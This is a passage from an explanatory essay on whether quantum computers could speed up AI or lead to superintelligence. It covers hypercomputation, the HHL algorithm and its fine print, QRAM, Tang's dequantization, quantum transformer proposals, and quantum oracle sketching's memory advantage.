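The reply weakens Tegmark's microtubule figure, but the revised model still falls short by a factor of at least a hundred unless the assumed shielding is included. The calculation also uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin, and a joint superposition of a billion tubulins would normally be much more fragile. Rosa and Faber concluded in *Quantum Models of Mind* that decoherence rules out the Penrose-Hameroff theory, though not every quantum account of the brain. Henry Stapp, a physicist with a rival quantum theory of mind, answered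 Tegmark in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. He accepted that decoherence in the brain destroys the effects that quantum computers use, but said his own theory didn't depend on them.

Later experiments haven't confirmed the proposal. In 2020 physicists at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory looked for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravitational collapse should produce and didn't find it. In 2024 researchers reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to pass out under anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they could do so without quantum computation.

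### What no quantum computer can compute

Hypercomputation means computing something that no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard model of an ordinary computer is the Turing machine, which follows a finite list of rules and has unlimited memory. Alan Turing proved that no such machine can determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write another program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of the result, stopping if H outputs "runs forever" and running forever if H outputs "stops". H would be wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist.

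Quantum computers can't get around Turing's proof, because a classical computer can simulate them, given enough time and memory. The list of amplitudes takes up about 18 million gigabytes for 50 qubits, and no computer could ever store the list for 300. But the proof applies even to computers with unlimited time and memory, so these limits don't affect it.

Proposals for hypercomputers usually rely on something infinite, such as infinitely precise measurements or infinitely many steps in a finite time. Holevo's bound limits what anyone can read out of a qubit to one bit, even though describing its continuously varying amplitudes exactly could take infinitely many bits.

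Penrose's argument applies to quantum computers as much as to laptops. His non-computable step is a collapse caused by gravity, which isn't part of the standard quantum mechanics that engineers use to build quantum computers. Measurements on a quantum computer give random results, but a classical computer can calculate their probabilities, and random bits don't help solve Turing's problem. If Penrose were right, matching a human mind would take a third kind of machine, based on physics that nobody has yet discovered, which would be a reason to expect superintelligence later.

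### Grabowska and Gunia's argument

Grabowska and Gunia made hypercomputation the centre of a 2024 paper in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, the most direct peer-reviewed treatment of whether quantum computers could bring about superintelligence. They concluded that quantum computers can't contribute to it through a singularity. Their main argument has four premises, though they leave the third partly unstated:

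1. Creating a superintelligence depends on increasing computing power.
2. Classical computers face limits on what they can compute.
3. Quantum computers would help only by getting past those limits.
4. The same limits apply to every physical machine, including quantum computers.

They write that reaching the singularity through quantum computing seems to require crossing both Turing's limit on what a machine can compute at all and the limit on what it can compute in a reasonable time.

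Quantum computers can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, but a superintelligence doesn't have to either. It only has to be much smarter than the best humans, and unless Penrose is right, humans don't exceed that limit themselves. Chess programs beat every human player without exceeding it or working out perfect play.

The argument would also imply that faster classical chips couldn't contribute to superintelligence, since they don't cross Turing's limit either. That contradicts the premise that superintelligence depends on computing power. A quantum computer that made part of AI research ten times faster would save time without computing anything uncomputable.

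Grabowska and Gunia accept that quantum computers have an advantage in solving some problems, including factoring, in a reasonable time. Quantum computers probably can't quickly solve NP-complete problems, the hardest puzzles whose answers are easy to check. People can't either, so this limit doesn't stop a machine from surpassing them.

Some of the paper's wording makes its conclusion look stronger than it is. John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" for a quantum computer doing something that classical computers can't do in practice, whether or not the task is useful. Google claimed to have achieved this in 2019. Grabowska and Gunia sometimes use the term to mean solving problems previously thought unsolvable, and then conclude that supremacy doesn't appear feasible. They also list Bostrom among those who tied superintelligence to quantum technology, although the only such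 link in his 1998 article is the "maybe" in a note.

There is still a good case against expecting quantum computers to speed up everything. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Several studies found that quantum methods give a quadratic speedup in choosing actions, but Grabowska and Gunia point out that learning also depends on how many times the system interacts with its surroundings. If a robot practises a task 10,000 times, at ten seconds a try, and spends a tenth of a second on each decision, the tries take about 28 hours and the decisions about 17 minutes. Even instant decisions would save only those 17 minutes. Practice in a simulation leaves more room for a speedup, because a quantum computer could in principle run the simulation as well.

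Their other example is Bayesian inference, which means updating the probabilities of possible causes as evidence comes in. Thirty yes-or-no variables already have about a billion combinations, and exact inference in large networks is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Grabowska and Gunia are wrong to say that the problems quantum computers solve efficiently don't overlap with NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, since factoring belongs to both. Still, quantum computers probably can't make exact inference fast in general. This matters less for AI because people and AI systems can get by with approximations. Grabowska and Gunia cite evidence that human minds look for satisfactory answers rather than the best possible ones.

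They also found no good evidence for a quantum mind. They repeat Scott Aaronson's observation that people are no better at factoring large numbers than at other calculations, which would be odd if our brains were quantum computers.

### A quantum version of the ideal agent

Hypercomputation would help with one theoretical model of intelligence, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is an agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gives simpler worlds more weight. A world whose shortest description is a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit world starts with about one in a million. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can find the shortest description in every case.

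*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) describes a version of AIXI in which the agent and its world can both be quantum systems. The agent can apply quantum gates to the world or measure it, and it weighs possible worlds by the length of the shortest program for a quantum computer. These lengths are uncomputable too. The agent also has new difficulties, because measuring the world changes it, and an unknown quantum state can't be copied to test it again. Perrier sketches a proof that the agent's beliefs would approach the truth, but says proving this remains an open question and calls the agent impractical to build.

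Perrier's clearest example of a quantum advantage is a world built around boson sampling, an experiment in which photons pass through a network of mirrors and beam splitters and land in a pattern that classical computers are thought unable to predict efficiently. An agent whose rewards depended on those patterns would do better with a quantum computer. In worlds with little entanglement (the correlations between quantum systems that make them hard to simulate), Perrier expects a classical agent to come close to the quantum one in a reasonable time. An idealised classical AIXI with no time limit could also calculate the odds for the photons, so the quantum advantage is only in speed, and only in worlds that are hard to simulate classically.

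## Check whether quantum linear algebra can speed up neural networks

If quantum computers can't compute anything new, they can only help AI by being faster, and they have to be faster at the work AI data centres do. Nearly all of that work is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Several well-known quantum algorithms also work on matrices, and some could give exponential speedups.

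### Where the computing goes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by one matrix after another, with cheaper steps in between. The entries of the matrices are the model's parameters, also called weights. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error, and that costs about 4 FLOP more. This gives the usual rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. For a model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, the total is

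6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in a large training run, so 20,000 of them would take about three months.

That calculation covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Afterwards, in reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates and 6 for each token it learns from. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. At that rate, a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would use as much computing in a month as the pretraining run did.

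The rule is rough because it leaves out the comparisons a model makes between tokens, which take a lot of compute for long texts, and because some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. But pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference all consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A large speedup in matrix multiplication would pass the first test from the opening section, because it would speed up a real bottleneck.

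### Multiplying matrices directly

Multiplying two N × N matrices the ordinary way takes about N³ steps, because the result has N² entries and each needs N multiplications. Some classical methods need fewer steps for very large matrices, but programmers rarely use them. A quantum method takes roughly N²/ε steps, where ε is the acceptable error. The matrices in the largest Llama 3 model have sides of about 16,000, so the quantum method could reduce the number of steps by a factor of up to 16,000, or up to 160 if the error has to be below 1%.

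This doesn't come close to making up for the slowness of quantum hardware. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina et al., 2025) compares how much computation a dollar buys on a quantum computer and on a GPU. A small superconducting quantum computer rents for about $1.50 a second and runs at about two million steps a second. After allowing for error correction and for gates that run in parallel, the paper estimates about 10⁵ reliable operations per dollar. A rented H100 GPU does about 10¹⁸ per dollar, which is 10¹³ times as many.

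The quantum method therefore breaks even when 10¹³ × N² = N³, or N = 10¹³. Multiplying matrices that large would take a classical computer 10³⁹ operations, more than ten trillion times as many as the pretraining run above.

The figure of 10¹³ depends on rental prices for small, early machines, and those prices could fall a lot. But it also counts one quantum gate as one floating-point operation, which favors quantum computers, since multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the assumptions in their forecast, the break-even date for ordinary matrix multiplication almost always stayed beyond 2050. They thought much faster hardware, such as quantum computers that use light, could change this.

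### The Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd algorithm

An exponential speedup could overcome even a 10¹³-fold slowdown. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) describes the best-known candidate, an algorithm usually called HHL. Given a matrix A and a list of numbers b, HHL looks for the list x that satisfies Ax = b.

HHL uses the eigenvectors of A, which are directions that A stretches or shrinks without turning. The stretch factor for each direction is its eigenvalue, λ. Solving the equation means splitting b into these directions and dividing each part by its λ. The quantum computer does this as follows:

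1. It prepares a state whose amplitudes are the entries of b. For N entries, this takes log₂N qubits.
2. It applies a process based on A for many different lengths of time in superposition. The phase of each eigenvector turns at a rate set by its λ, and from this the machine writes λ into a second group of qubits.
3. It adds one more qubit and rotates it so that its amplitude for 1 is C/λ, where C is a small constant. This is the division.
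4. It reverses step 2 to erase the λs, which would otherwise spoil the interference between the parts.
5. It measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold x as amplitudes. If the result is 0, the attempt has failed and the machine starts again.
6. It measures some feature of x, such as the total weight of a group of entries.

For example, let A have rows (5/8, 3/8) and (3/8, 5/8), and let b be (1, 0). The eigenvalues are 1 and 1/4, and b contains equal amounts of the two eigenvectors. With C = 1/4, step 3 gives the extra qubit an amplitude of 1/4 for the first eigenvector and 1 for the second, so step 5 succeeds 17 times in 32. The correct answer is x = (2.5, −1.5), but the user never sees those numbers. Measuring the final qubit gives 0 about 74% of the time and 1 about 26% of the time, in proportion to the squares of 2.5 and 1.5.

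The running time depends on N, the sparsity s, the condition number κ and the error ε. The sparsity is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A large κ makes step 5 fail more often and requires step 2 to measure small eigenvalues more precisely. In the original version, the time grows as log(N) × s²κ²/ε. Conjugate gradient, a good classical method, takes about N × s√κ × log(1/ε) for a common class of matrices.

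The survey *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024) describes later versions that depend less on s, κ and ε. The table uses a simplified formula for these versions, log(N) × sκ/ε, and assumes a trillion unknowns, ten non-zero entries per row and an error of 1%.

| κ | HHL, original version | HHL, later versions | Conjugate gradient |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
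| 10,000 | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

With κ at 100, the later versions take about a hundred million times fewer steps than the classical method. If each of their steps costs 10¹³ times as much, they are still more expensive at this size and would break even at about 10¹⁷ unknowns. Because the number of quantum steps grows only with the logarithm of N, cheaper quantum hardware would lower the break-even size almost in proportion.

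The speedup is very probably real. Harrow and colleagues showed how to write any quantum program as a system of linear equations. A classical method that matched HHL on every suitable system could therefore efficiently simulate any quantum computer, which few researchers think is possible. But the systems this produces are artificial, and neural networks don't work mainly by solving linear equations. HHL matters for AI mainly because it can be adapted to multiply by matrices, as neural networks do. If step 3 multiplies by λ instead of dividing by it, the algorithm applies A to b.

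### The fine print

Aaronson's *Read the fine print* (*Nature Physics*, 2015; also titled *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*) lists four conditions that HHL must meet to keep its exponential speedup. Many later algorithms must meet the same conditions.

First, the input has to get into the machine quickly. If a quantum computer reads a trillion trained weights one at a time, at a microsecond each, loading them takes about 11.6 days. Sixteen H100s can read the same weights from their own memory in about a fiftieth of a second, at one byte per weight. Measurement also destroys the quantum state, so the quantum computer has to load the weights again each time it repeats the calculation. A hundred repetitions would take more than three years. No simple formula describes trained weights, so the quantum computer can't calculate them instead of reading them.

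The matrix must also have a form that the quantum computer can apply quickly. Matrices with few non-zero entries per row qualify, but most matrices in language models are dense, with thousands of non-zero entries per row.

The condition number, κ, also has to stay small. If κ grows in proportion to N, or even to a fixed root of N, the exponential speedup disappears. This is a problem for methods that use the curvature of a network's error, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. The matrix that describes this curvature typically has many eigenvalues close to zero, which make κ large. HHL can leave out the directions that correspond to those eigenvalues, but then it solves only part of the problem.

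Finally, the speedup holds only if the user needs just a summary of the answer. Reading all N entries of x requires running the algorithm roughly N times. This is a serious obstacle for training, which has to output every weight. Inference is a better fit because it outputs one token at a time.

Newton's method, a training method that uses curvature to choose better steps, shows how these conditions combine. For a trillion weights, the curvature matrix has 10²⁴ entries, far too many for a classical computer to store. HHL is well suited to inverting it. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that, once the time to get classical data in and out is counted, each step still takes time at least proportional to the number of weights. The quantum version might still be faster than the classical version of Newton's method, but nobody uses the classical version at this scale. To speed up training,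 it would also have to beat ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error and already needs little computation per step.

Some problems satisfy all four conditions. Aaronson's example is a proposal by Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse to calculate how an object scatters radio waves. The input comes from a formula, the matrix is sparse, κ seems to stay small, and engineers want only a summary. But Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse couldn't rule out that a classical algorithm could do this restricted job just as fast.

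### What QRAM would change

An ordinary memory chip looks up one address at a time. QRAM would look up many in superposition, turning Σαⱼ|j⟩|0⟩ into Σαⱼ|j⟩|mⱼ⟩, where mⱼ is the item stored at address j. A fast QRAM would remove the 11.6-day delay for each repetition. Someone would still have to write the trillion weights into it once, but inference could then reuse them. QRAM would help less with training, because each training step changes nearly all the weights, which would then have to be rewritten to memory.

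The leading design is a binary tree of switches called a bucket brigade. With a trillion items, the tree has about 40 levels, so a lookup passes through only about 40 switches to reach any one item. Errors therefore grow slowly with the size of the memory. But the tree needs about a trillion switches, and a superposition of addresses involves all of them.

Error correction makes this much worse because the machine has to protect every switch, not only the 40 on one path. At a thousand physical qubits per protected switch, that takes about 10¹⁵ physical qubits. HHL-type algorithms make few enough lookups that a very accurate QRAM might work without full error correction, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that its errors could limit some algorithms to memories of around 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) items.

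Aaronson also pointed out that QRAM has to be passive, meaning that it can't need a separate working processor for each item it stores. If it did, the fair comparison would be with a classical computer that has just as many processors, which could solve the linear equations in about log²N steps by working in parallel. Some of these complaints also apply to ordinary memory, which needs hardware and power in proportion to its size, but engineers already make ordinary memory cheaply. *A Survey of Quantum Transformers* (2025) warns that QRAM may be harder to build than a fault-tolerant quantum computer and could need decades of hardware development.

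### How Tang removed an exponential speedup

Even with QRAM, dequantization could eliminate an exponential speedup. The best-known case began in 2016, when Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. The algorithm uses a table of m customers and n products, and assumes that a small number k of taste patterns explain most of it, so the table is close to a matrix of rank k. The running time grows with a power of k and with log(mn), while the best classical algorithms then known took time that grew with powers of m and n.

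John Preskill's survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) called this a significant speedup for a real use of machine learning, but added that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't do the same. Six months later, *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), by Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate supervised by Aaronson, showed that a classical computer could. Her algorithm's running time also grew with a power of k and with log(mn).

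The form in which the quantum algorithm receives its data was crucial. Suppose a customer rates four products 1, 2, 2 and 4. The squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16. A tree stores these squares at the bottom, the sums 5 and 20 above them, and the total, 25, at the top. A quantum computer needs these sums to quickly prepare a state with amplitudes 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 and 4/5.

But a classical computer can use the same tree to draw a product at random. It goes right from the top with probability 20/25 and then right again with probability 16/20, so it reaches the fourth product with probability 16/25. Measuring the quantum state gives the fourth product with the same probability. With a million products, the classical draw takes only about 20 steps.

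These draws can replace much of the quantum computation. Suppose a program needs the overlap between two lists u and v, which is the sum of all the products uᵢvᵢ. Each list is scaled so that its squares add up to 1. The program repeatedly draws a position i with probability uᵢ² and computes vᵢ/uᵢ. The average of about 10,000 of these ratios gives the overlap to within roughly 0.01, however long the lists are.

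Tang's algorithm uses draws like these to pick a limited number of rows and columns from the table. The number depends on k and the accuracy required, but not on m or n. Ordinary linear algebra on this small sample approximates the main patterns of taste, and further draws produce a recommendation. Tang (2019) argued in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* that if a quantum algorithm starts with quantum states already prepared, a fair comparison should give its classical rival equally convenient access to the data.

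The classical version is still slower, but polynomially rather than exponentially. Estimating the overlap to within an error ε takes a number of steps that grows as 1/ε² classically and as 1/ε on a quantum computer, so a 1% error takes about 10,000 classical steps or 100 quantum steps. For more complicated problems, the number of classical steps can grow as high powers of the rank and accuracy, although later work has reduced some of these powers. These gaps could matter if a quantum step took about the same resources as a classical one, but if it takes 10¹³ times as much, the quantum algorithm would need more than 10¹³ times fewer steps to come out ahead.

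Tang's method needs low-rank matrices, so it doesn't work in HHL's original setting, where the matrices are sparse and have high rank. It also doesn't work for Fourier transforms. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proved that a classical computer needs at least about √n/log n steps to compare one random list of length n with the Fourier transform of another, while a quantum computer needs only a logarithmic number once both lists are loaded.

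If a dense weight matrix has low rank, Tang's approach may remove the exponential speedup. A high-rank matrix slows down the quantum computer when it is accessed from QRAM in the standard way, because the running time grows with the Frobenius norm (the combined size of all the entries) and not only with the matrix's largest stretch factor. For an N × N matrix that stretches every direction equally, this multiplies the running time by √N, which is 128 when N is 16,384.

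### Training large models

No one has yet shown that any of the proposals for modern networks gives an advantage on a full task, including loading the data, running the hardware and reading the answer. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2024) is the most ambitious proposal for training. Liu, Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a quantum computer can train a model with n weights for T steps in time that grows as T² or even T, multiplied by a power of log(n). Classical training takes time proportional to n at every step.

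HHL solves systems of linear equations, but in gradient descent the change in each weight usually depends on the weights in a non-linear way. Liu and colleagues handle this by adding variables. Suppose a weight u changes by −u² at each step. If we treat u² as a separate variable v, then u changes by −v, which is linear. But the change in v involves u³ and u⁴, which need variables of their own, and so on without end. The algorithm keeps only a finite number of these variables, combines all T steps into one large system of linear equations, and solves it with a version of HHL.

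Cutting off the list is safe only if errors tend to shrink as training goes on, a property called dissipation. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also has to be small, and the model and its weights have to be sparse. Liu and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by simulating the process on classical computers, using an image-recognition network called ResNet. In a version with 7 million parameters, they kept the largest 10% of the weights from an already trained network and trained it further. Their measure of the error fell at first and then grew exponentially. To control it, they proposed reading out the weights every 100 steps and loading them back in, which reduced accuracy. Ten steps of ordinary training after each readout repaired much of the damage. For a version with 103 million parameters, they examined only the curvature and didn't run the training.

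The theorem falls well short of showing that quantum computers could speed up the training of a language model. Ordinary computers do the original training before the quantum part begins. Keeping 10% of the weights also isn't sparse enough to preserve an exponential speedup, because 10% of n still grows in proportion to n. For a trillion-parameter model, it is 100 billion weights. By Holevo's bound, reading even one bit per weight from about 40 qubits would take 2.5 billion runs, and the scheme needs a readout every 100 steps. Liu and colleagues claim an advantage only over the particular training methods they compare with, not over every classical algorithm for the same job.

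Gundlach and colleagues looked at two other proposals for training. One, from 2019, speeds up training by a factor related to the number of connections per neuron. That number is about 16,000 in the largest Llama 3 model, much smaller than the hardware slowdown. The other, from 2021, applies to extremely wide networks, for which training reduces to inverting a matrix of similarities between training examples. HHL is suited to this task, and the method's designers checked that HHL's conditions hold for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. But the method produces only the answer a trained network would have given, not the trained weights, so every later question needs the quantum computer again.

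Gundlach and colleagues thought preparing the training data was more promising. AI companies group similar documents to remove duplicates and choose useful examples. If the data fall into clear groups, a quantum algorithm called q-means with access to QRAM has a running time that barely depends on the number of documents. But grouping is already a small part of the computation. Comparing ten trillion items with a thousand group centres, using a thousand numbers for each item, takes about 10¹⁹ operations per pass, less than a millionth of the pretraining run. Researchers have since also found a classical sampling version of q-means.

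### Running transformers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer's main component, attention, compares each token with the others to determine which ones matter for predicting the next. *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures* (Guo, Yu et al., 2024) works out how a quantum computer could run one layer of a transformer. The method represents each matrix as a block encoding, a larger quantum operation that contains a scaled-down copy of the matrix in one corner. Quantum gates can then multiply these matrices, approximate the non-linear steps with polynomials, and prepare the layer's output as the amplitudes of a quantum state.

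The design assumes a trained model with available block encodings. To predict from N tokens, each represented by d numbers, it uses these encodings about d¹·⁵√N times, compared with Nd + d² classical steps. For d = 16,384, the counts are as follows.

| Tokens in the input | Quantum queries | Classical steps | Ratio |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 10,000 | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 2 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 3 |
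| 1,000,000 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 8 |

The ratios ignore constants and logarithms, and a single query takes many gates. Even without that overhead, the saving is only a factor of eight for a million tokens, about the length of ten novels. Guo and colleagues checked part of their assumptions on open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that the sizes of the matrices generally grew as their estimate requires, although some models varied a lot. Guo and colleagues say they don't prove an advantage for the full task.

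Adding layers is even harder, because the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of layers if each layer's output feeds directly into the next. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, and if each one doubled the computation, the total would rise by a factor of about 10³⁸. The alternative is to measure the output after each layer and load it again, which brings back the overhead of readout and loading. Classical systems also save intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuse them for every new token. A quantum computer can't copy unknown quantum states, so it would have to measure those results or calculate them again.

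Later designs have made some progress on the layers. *Towards Fault-Tolerant Quantum Deep Learning* (2024) worked out quantum versions of ResNet and the transformer and counted the queries each part needs. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) gave what it describes as the first guarantees for running a multi-layer network on a quantum computer from start to finish. It covers convolutions, which are common in image recognition, and includes a way to multiply by certain dense, high-rank matrices without the Frobenius-norm penalty.

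The size of the speedup in that work depends on the QRAM. Under the most favourable assumptions, the time grows only with powers of the logarithms of the input size and the number of weights. Under the other two sets of assumptions, the speedup is quartic (N steps become about N¹ᐟ⁴) or quadratic. With quantum operations costing 10¹³ times as much as classical ones, even a quartic speedup breaks even only at about 2 × 10¹⁷ classical operations, while generating one token with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹² operations.

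The access problem remains in the newest work. According to the review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), the running times of all these algorithms depend on how the machine gets its data and returns its answers, and especially on QRAM. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) add that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem themselves. Their alternative, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM and would mainly save memory.

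## Check whether a small quantum memory can replace a large classical one

Most of the quantum methods in the previous section need data in superposition, but real-world data arrives one item at a time. Quantum oracle sketching lets a quantum computer use such data in superposition without storing it. With this technique, Zhao, Neven, Preskill and colleagues proved in April 2026 that a small quantum computer can do some ordinary machine-learning tasks for which any classical computer needs exponentially more memory. Unlike most proofs of quantum advantage, theirs doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about what classical computers can't do, so no better classical algorithm can remove the memory gap in general.

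This is the strongest recent result against the sceptics. But the quantum computer saves only memory, and it needs more time and data to do so.

### Building a query from a stream of samples

In the hidden-pattern problem from the first section, the quantum computer had a routine that could, in one query, flip the sign of every string whose answer was 1. Suppose it instead has only a stream of random examples, each a three-bit string and its answer. Quantum oracle sketching builds the query from this stream.

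An amplitude is a complex number, so we can picture it as an arrow. The arrow's angle is called the phase, and turning the arrow halfway round flips the amplitude's sign. The machine holds three qubits in a superposition of all eight strings. When an example with answer 1 arrives, the machine turns the arrow for that example's string by a small angle and discards the example. When the answer is 0, it leaves the arrow unchanged.

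With 8,000 examples, each string turns up about 1,000 times, so the machine turns the arrow by 0.18 degrees each time, a thousandth of a half-turn. By the end, the arrows of the strings with answer 1 have turned by about 180 degrees and the others haven't moved. One query to the routine would have produced the same signs, but the machine never stored more than one example at a time.

For N possible items and M samples, each turn is πN/M radians. The register needs only log₂N qubits, plus some workspace. Turning a single arrow takes a sequence of gates across the whole register.

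### The cost in samples

The turns don't add up perfectly, because the samples are random. If a string turns up 1,030 times instead of 1,000, its arrow turns 185.4 degrees. The number of appearances typically differs from its average, M/N, by about √(M/N), so the angle is off by about

(πN/M) × √(M/N) = π√(N/M).

The machine overshoots about as often as it undershoots, so most of the effect cancels on average. The remainder is about half the square of the angle error, or π²N/2M. The error of a query is proportional to N/M, so a query with error ε needs about N/ε samples.

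An algorithm that makes Q queries needs a fresh batch of samples for each one. The errors also add up, so each query can have an error of only ε/Q, which takes NQ/ε samples. The total is

M ≈ Q × NQ/ε = NQ²/ε.

Zhao and colleagues proved that this is the best possible growth rate. They also explained why a more obvious version of the idea fails. With small random rotations of a general kind, errors spread between amplitudes, and one query needs about N² samples. A classical computer with almost no memory could do as well with that many samples, by waiting about N samples for each of the N items to appear. Oracle sketching avoids the problem because each rotation affects only one amplitude.

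The same method can build queries to lists of numbers and sparse matrices, the forms that most machine-learning data take. It also works with noisy or repetitive data, although a stream that repeats every sample R times needs about R times as many samples. Once the machine can make these queries, it can run the successors of HHL.

### Getting the answer out

For film reviews, the solution might be a list of weights showing how strongly each word suggests a favourable review. The quantum computer holds these weights as amplitudes, so by Holevo's bound it needs a huge number of runs to output the whole list.

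Zhao and colleagues' solution builds on classical shadows, a technique that Huang, Kueng and Preskill published in 2020. The quantum computer prepares the same state many times, each time applying randomly chosen gates before measuring it. An ordinary computer records the gates and the results. Each record contains very little information, but the ordinary computer can later combine the records to estimate many properties of the state, including ones nobody had chosen when the measurements were made.

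Ordinary shadows can lose the signs of the weights, which determine whether a review counts as favourable. The new version adds a qubit that makes the solution interfere with a known reference state, so the sign affects the measured probabilities. This produces a small classical file that can label any number of new reviews, as long as each contains only a few of the possible words. Holevo's bound still holds because nobody can recover the full list of weights from the file.

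### Why a classical computer needs more memory

The theorems cover two tasks besides solving linear equations. One is classification with a support vector machine, which learns one weight per feature and labels a new item by whether its weighted sum is positive or negative. The other is dimension reduction by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and gives each item a position along it. For data with D features, the quantum computer's size grows as a power of log D, while a classical computer that performs equally well needs memory that grows almost in proportion to D.

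The proof spreads the useful information over blocks of N noisy samples, so that a computer has to combine information from different blocks. A computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. In M samples there are M/N blocks, so it can gather only about S × M/N bits in total. This has to be at least Q_C, the number of queries a classical algorithm would need to solve the problem. If the classical computer gets the same NQ² samples as the quantum one (leaving out the error), then

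S × Q² ≥ Q_C, or S ≥ Q_C/Q².

A quadratic speedup therefore isn't enough to guarantee a memory saving. For a search of an unsorted list, Q_C is about N and Q is about √N, so the formula shows only that the classical computer needs at least about one bit of memory. Comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another, as in the previous section, can guarantee a large saving, because in the strongest versions of this problem the quantum computer needs a constant number of queries and the classical one needs nearly N. Zhao and colleagues constructed classification and dimension-reduction problems with this comparison built into them.

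They also proved that when the data's patterns change over time, a classical computer with too little memory needs superpolynomially more samples and time, meaning more than any fixed power of N. Neither result applies to a classical computer that can store all the data, because it can also simulate such a small quantum computer with little extra memory.

The result may revive some uses that dequantization seemed to have ruled out. Tang's recommendation algorithm leaves the quantum computer with only a polynomial speedup, but if that speedup is more than quadratic, the quantum computer could still need exponentially less memory.

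### Tests on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the saving on four public data sets. The two main ones were film reviews from IMDb, labelled by whether the reviewer liked the film, and gene-activity readings from about 68,000 blood cells, labelled by cell type. The other two were newsgroup posts and chemical compounds that might bind to thrombin, a blood-clotting protein.

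Nobody ran the quantum algorithm for these tests, even in simulation, because classical computers can't simulate such long programs on about 60 qubits. In theory the algorithm approaches the exact solution if it gets enough samples. The researchers therefore computed the exact solution on an ordinary computer and used its accuracy as the quantum score. They worked out the memory for classification from a formula:

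2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4.

N is the number of items, D is the number of features, s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 different words and s = 30,000, the formula gives 55, which counts 54 logical qubits and one ordinary number. Doubling N, D and s adds only three qubits.

They compared oracle sketching with several kinds of algorithm. Sparse-matrix methods and quantum algorithms that use QRAM store every non-zero entry. Streaming methods look at one item at a time and store only a list of weights. The simplest ones shorten the list by merging features at random, so "superb" and "tedious" might share a weight. According to the summary in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026), oracle sketching used about six orders of magnitude less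 memory than the sparse-matrix and QRAM methods, and four orders less than the streaming methods.

The comparison also included two more sophisticated streaming programs, AWM-Sketch and MISSION, which learn which features matter most and store those exactly. AWM-Sketch was up to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than simple merging at intermediate memory sizes, but at most 0.2 points more accurate at the largest. To match the quantum score, every streaming method needed more than 10,000 stored numbers on three of the data sets and more than 2,000 on the chemical compounds. These minimums are only about 170 and 30 times 60, so in some cases the saving may be much smaller than four orders of magnitude.

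Even the largest saving is small in absolute terms. Storing 60 million numbers, a million times as many as 60, takes 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a phone. But a single logical qubit can require up to a thousand physical qubits, plus ordinary electronics to correct its errors.

The tests also didn't account for the number of samples, because every method got as many as it needed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a straightforward estimate from their theorems gives impractical numbers for real data. If the signal that separates the two classes is about 10⁻⁴, the readout alone could require on the order of 10⁸ passes over the data, while the streaming methods needed tens. They expect the true number to be lower, because a program can label a review correctly without calculating its score precisely, but checking this would require simulating the full circuits. They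 have since changed the abstract to say that the tests "provide evidence for" the advantage, rather than "validate" it.

### A memory advantage is not a time advantage

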